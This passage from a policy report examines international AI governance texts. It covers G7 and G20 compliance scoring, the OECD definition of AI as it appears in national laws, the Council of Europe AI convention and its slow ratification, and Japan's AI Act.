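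In Chile, UNESCO spent a year on its assessment with the government and a consultancy, and recommended changes to the national AI policy and to the institutions that govern AI. In May 2024 the government published an updated policy and sent Congress a bill on AI. UNESCO may well have improved a reform that Chile wanted anyway. Its task had been to give advice "for the update of Chile's National AI Policy", so an update was apparently already planned. The bill also sorts AI systems into classes of risk and bans the riskiest, an approach closer to the EU's AI Act than to UNESCO's Recommendation.

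### How researchers score the G7

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has published annual reports on compliance since 1996. For its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), analysts selected 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025 and looked for public evidence of what each member had done by 1 June 2026.

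A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The analysts average the members' scores (S) and convert the result into a percentage (P) using the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), so an average of −1 becomes 0% and an average of 0 becomes 50%.

Two of the 20 commitments were specifically about AI. In one of them, leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized companies, including support for access to computing power. The scores were:

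| Member | Score |
|---|---|
| Canada | +1 |
| France | +1 |
| Germany | +1 |
| Italy | +1 |
| Japan | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 |
| United States | 0 |
| European Union | +1 |
| Sum | +6 |

Dividing 6 by the eight members gives an average of +0.75. Adding 1 and multiplying by 50 converts this to 87.5%, which the researchers round to 88%. The other AI commitment, on using AI to make energy systems secure and affordable, also scored 88%, and Japan and Britain each scored 0 on it. The average for all 20 commitments was 80%.

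The scoring gives half credit for work in progress, so a score of 88% does not mean that the G7 did 88% of what it promised. If all eight members had started a programme and finished nothing, they would still have scored 50%. The Seoul ministers' plan to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit might also earn 50%, because the surveys and workshops that followed count as work in progress, even though the governments never produced the proposals.

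The scores also depend on what the analysts accept as compliance. In a commitment on skills for the quantum technology sector, which they scored by the same method, leaders promised to "promote" certain policies. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen define the word to include renewing or supporting old efforts, and add that "it should not have to be a new initiative". Canada received full marks, and the first piece of evidence listed is a grant of about C$656,000 for a project that helps women with episodic disabilities at work. The project has no obvious connection to quantum technology or to the summit.

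Governments' own reports can give a different impression from the scores. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* collects members' accounts of what they have done. Japan's account lists 178 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) for AI skills, computing resources, research and use. The Toronto analysts still gave Japan only partial marks on small companies, which is consistent with its account because much of that money is for AI in general.

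### Is 92% compliance good news?

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) puts average compliance with AI commitments since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects. John Kirton, who has long led the Toronto research, concludes from these scores that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home".

The evidence for this is thin because the average comes from only four scores: 75% for 2018, 100% for 2019, 94% for 2021 and 100% for 2023. By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made 57 commitments on AI from 2018 to 2024, so the researchers had scored about 7% of them. The 2019 and 2021 commitments were also easy to keep, since a government could do so by sending a delegation. In 2019 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and in 2021 they aimed to win partners' support for their approach before a meeting in Paris.

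*G7 France*, a book for the 2026 summit, reports a less favorable result from a larger sample. Across 22 scored commitments on digital subjects, it puts compliance at 74%, slightly below the G7's overall average.

The commitments also focus less on risks than they once did. In 2018, by Kirton's count, 21 of the leaders' 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. In the statement on AI and prosperity that the G7 (2025) issued at its summit in Canada, eight of 47 commitments mentioned risks. The Toronto group scored two AI commitments for that summit, both to spread AI, so a high score shows that governments support the technology but is little evidence of whether they have made anyone's AI system fairer or safer.

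### The nearest thing to an AI score for the G20

A sister group in Toronto applies the same scale to the G20. Its *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covers 13 of the 174 commitments from the Rio summit, none of them on AI. Members' compliance averaged 70%, with Brazil and the EU at 92% and the United States last at 27%.

The commitment closest to AI concerned digital platforms, such as social media. Leaders stressed that platforms should be transparent and responsible, and promised to work with them on this. Thirteen members scored +1, seven scored 0 and Mexico scored −1. The average across the 21 members was +0.57, or 79%.

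To receive full marks, a member had to take "strong action" in meetings with platforms and with other interested groups. China, whose government tightly controls what platforms may publish, received full marks. Wu and Kaur were judging whether governments had done what the leaders' sentence required, which was very little. They did not assess whether users in China or elsewhere could now find out why a platform had removed a post.

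The researchers prefer to score measurable commitments that a country could carry out, at least partly, within a year, which explains much about the scores for non-binding texts. A vague promise may never be scored, and a modest one easily scores well. An ambitious promise with a date, like the one on thresholds, is the most likely to fail visibly, so drafters have a reason to avoid it.

The scores do have some political use. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, told journalists that the University of Toronto had put the G7's compliance rate at about 80%, and that Germany did well with 87%. A leader who quotes a good score in public will find it harder to dismiss a bad one. The G20 has also begun to review its own performance. According to the G20 Research Group, the reviewers repeatedly mentioned a decline in the summits' performance in the review that South Africa's presidency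 published in December 2025.

### The OECD definition in law

Definitions are easier to trace than principles, because a legislator who copies a definition leaves matching wording in the law. The table compares legal definitions of AI with the OECD's.

| Legal text | Main elements of the definition | Relation to the OECD's wording |
|---|---|---|
| US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, 2020 | A machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" | Follows the 2019 version |
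| EU AI Act, 2024 | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives" | Follows the 2023 version, in a different order |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The same elements | Nearly identical to the 2023 version |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The same elements, for an "engineered or machine-based system" | Close to the 2023 version |
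| Japan's AI Act, 2025 | Technology that artificially replaces human cognition, reasoning and judgement | Independent |

The EU's case is the best documented. In its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission defined AI as software developed with techniques from a list that included machine learning, logic-based systems, and statistical methods. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the list and adopted the OECD's approach, which is based on inference. They explained in the Act's preamble that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI".

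But influence went in both directions. The Commission's 2021 proposal included "content" among the outputs of an AI system, and the OECD added the word only in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act. Twenty-two of the OECD's 38 members also belong to the EU, so European governments helped write the international definition that they then cited as a reason for their own.

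In 2020, the US Congress copied the OECD's 2019 wording into federal law, including the reference to human-defined objectives. The OECD dropped that phrase in 2023, but the statute did not change. This is a disadvantage of copying, because an outdated phrase in a statute, unlike the old wording in the G20's copy of the principles, can affect court decisions.

A shared definition determines which systems a law covers, but not what the law requires. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Another country could adopt the same definition and impose no duties.

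### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention covers much the same ground as the OECD's principles, but as a treaty. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, note that Europeans completed it at almost the same time as the AI Act, in the summer of 2024. The Act regulates products and the companies that make or use them, whereas the convention places duties on states.

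A state that becomes a party must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must apply principles including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It must also assess and reduce risks, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and give people a way to complain when AI seriously affects their rights. Parties report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done.

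Many of these duties are loosely worded. For example, a party must "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context" people know they are dealing with a chatbot. A citizen relying on that clause in court would first have to show that such notice was appropriate in her context. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* describes the language as largely about encouragement and promotion rather than precise legal rights.

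The exemptions are the more serious limit. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this a get-out clause. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the convention's flexible, principles-based approach but expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

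If a city uses an AI system to select welfare claimants for fraud checks, the convention's duties apply in full because the city is a public authority. The claimants should have a way to challenge what the system does. If a bank uses the same software on its customers, their protection depends on how their government chose to deal with private companies under the convention. If an intelligence service uses it to look for spies, the government does not have to apply the convention.

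Three signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. Every party has to do something about companies, so they are not fully exempt, but each government can decide how much to do.

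### One ratification in two years

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. By 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, the latest being Albania in June. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and no government appears to have followed by early December.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. According to the Council, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. Even if all four ratified by the end of December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

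A Council of Europe leaflet mentions "21 signatories including all G7 members", but France, Germany and Italy are not on the list of signatories. Like the other EU countries, they take part only through the EU. Unless others join, the three member states still needed must therefore come from the 15 that have signed for themselves. These include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but also Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino.

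Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which presents an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two explanations for the delay. The ordinary one is that ratifying takes more work than signing, because ministries have to check existing laws and parliaments may have to vote. The other is political. Once the treaty is in force, the conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor how parties carry it out. It is not a court and cannot punish anyone, but it could gradually establish what a government is expected to do.

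Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments that signed can present themselves as supporters of human rights in AI without having to change their laws. He thinks signing still matters, because under the law of treaties, a state that has signed should not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies.

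The convention has achieved less than supporters of binding rules would have hoped. After two years, it has less legal effect than the OECD's definition, which governments adopted voluntarily. The Loop expects even greater difficulties at the UN and cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was aimed at nuclear states.

### Japan's AI Act

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that was fully in effect by September. Japan had chaired the G20 when it adopted the AI principles and the G7 when it wrote the Hiroshima documents, so if these texts influenced any national law, one would expect it to be Japan's. In its contribution to the G7 roadmap, the Japanese government wrote that the Act aims to promote innovation while addressing risks, "in accordance with international guidelines". The government also wants to make Japan the world's best country for developing and using AI.

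The Act relies on guidance, as the Hiroshima code does. It instructs the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, promote research and train people. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Under the Act, companies should cooperate, but there are no fines for those that do not.

If a Japanese recruitment firm's software unfairly rejected older applicants, officials could investigate and publish advice under the Act. An applicant seeking compensation would have to use other laws. Once the relevant duties apply in the EU, the software's supplier there would have to check for such bias before selling it.

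Both laws are consistent with the OECD's principle of fairness, but one imposes large fines and the other imposes none, so the principle clearly did not determine that choice. Japan's Act is better evidence that international texts can give a national law its vocabulary and a process for keeping up with later guidelines.

### Would governments have done it anyway?

Political scientists have long debated this problem in other fields. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because they agree mainly to things they would have done anyway. High compliance then shows that the promises were easy to keep. A better measure is how far a government departs from what it would have done without the agreement, but nobody can observe that directly.

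Several of the cases above fit this argument. The EU passed the AI Act before it signed the convention, and when it ratified, it named the Act as its way of applying the convention to companies. The convention therefore seems to have required nothing new of the EU for private business. In July 2026, about ten weeks after ratifying, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. Japan follows international guidelines that it largely initiated. The Toronto researchers give credit for programmes that were already running before the summit.

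Those who think vague texts change little can also argue that most of these texts contain no requirement a government could violate. Ministers for and against regulation can both cite passages in them, so the outcome depends on domestic politics.

Supporters of non-binding texts usually make the more modest claim that the texts influence what a government does once it has decided to act. The definition in the AI Act is good evidence for this. The EU would have regulated AI without the OECD, but probably with a different definition, because the Commission had proposed one.

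An older OECD text had a similar effect. In 1980 the OECD adopted privacy guidelines, also as a non-binding recommendation. Eight years later, in 1988, Australia's Parliament passed a Privacy Act and named that recommendation in the preamble as one of its reasons. Given that delay, it may be too early to judge how the AI principles will affect countries that have not yet legislated.

International texts can also give officials a reason to work on a subject and to ask colleagues for help. At the 2025 summit in Canada, G7 leaders told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. The ministers produced one at the end of October, according to Kirton. It would probably not have existed in that form without the leaders' instruction. However, the main result was 21 further commitments, which make up the plan.

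North Macedonia, which signed the Council of Europe's convention in May 2026, may become a better example. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција* (2026) reports that the government will work with experts and civil society groups to analyse what ratification requires and bring national law into line. The justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to the country's legal system. A ready-made list of duties is more useful to a small justice ministry with no AI law than it was to the EU. The convention may therefore bring the most change in countries that have received little attention in the debate about it.

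Research on environmental agreements suggests when non-binding rules work. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a study led by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, found that non-binding commitments could achieve more than treaties, partly because governments accept more ambitious aims when they take on no legal duty. In 1987, for example, the countries around the North Sea set a non-binding aim of cutting certain pollutants by about half by 1995. The target was specific, and ministers met again to review progress.

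The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues recommendations against money laundering that are also not legally binding. Countries assess one another against them, and the task force publishes a list of those with serious shortcomings. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries changed their laws faster. Banks treat a listed country as risky, which makes business there more expensive, so its government has a strong reason to get off the list.

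The AI texts lack most of these features. The G7's Hiroshima code has a reporting system, but it covers companies rather than governments. UNESCO assesses only governments that invite it, and a poor result carries no financial penalty. The summit declarations contain few numerical targets with deadlines. The OECD would be the natural place for a stricter system, since its members already review one another on bribery and economic policy. That system would need questions with clear answers, such as whether a person denied a public benefit by an AI system can obtain the reasons and a review by a human.

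Governments would resist a public list of poor performers, and those that have kept AI rules voluntary would resist it most. For now, the closest equivalent is the work in Toronto, where volunteer analysts score a few AI promises a year without direct funding.
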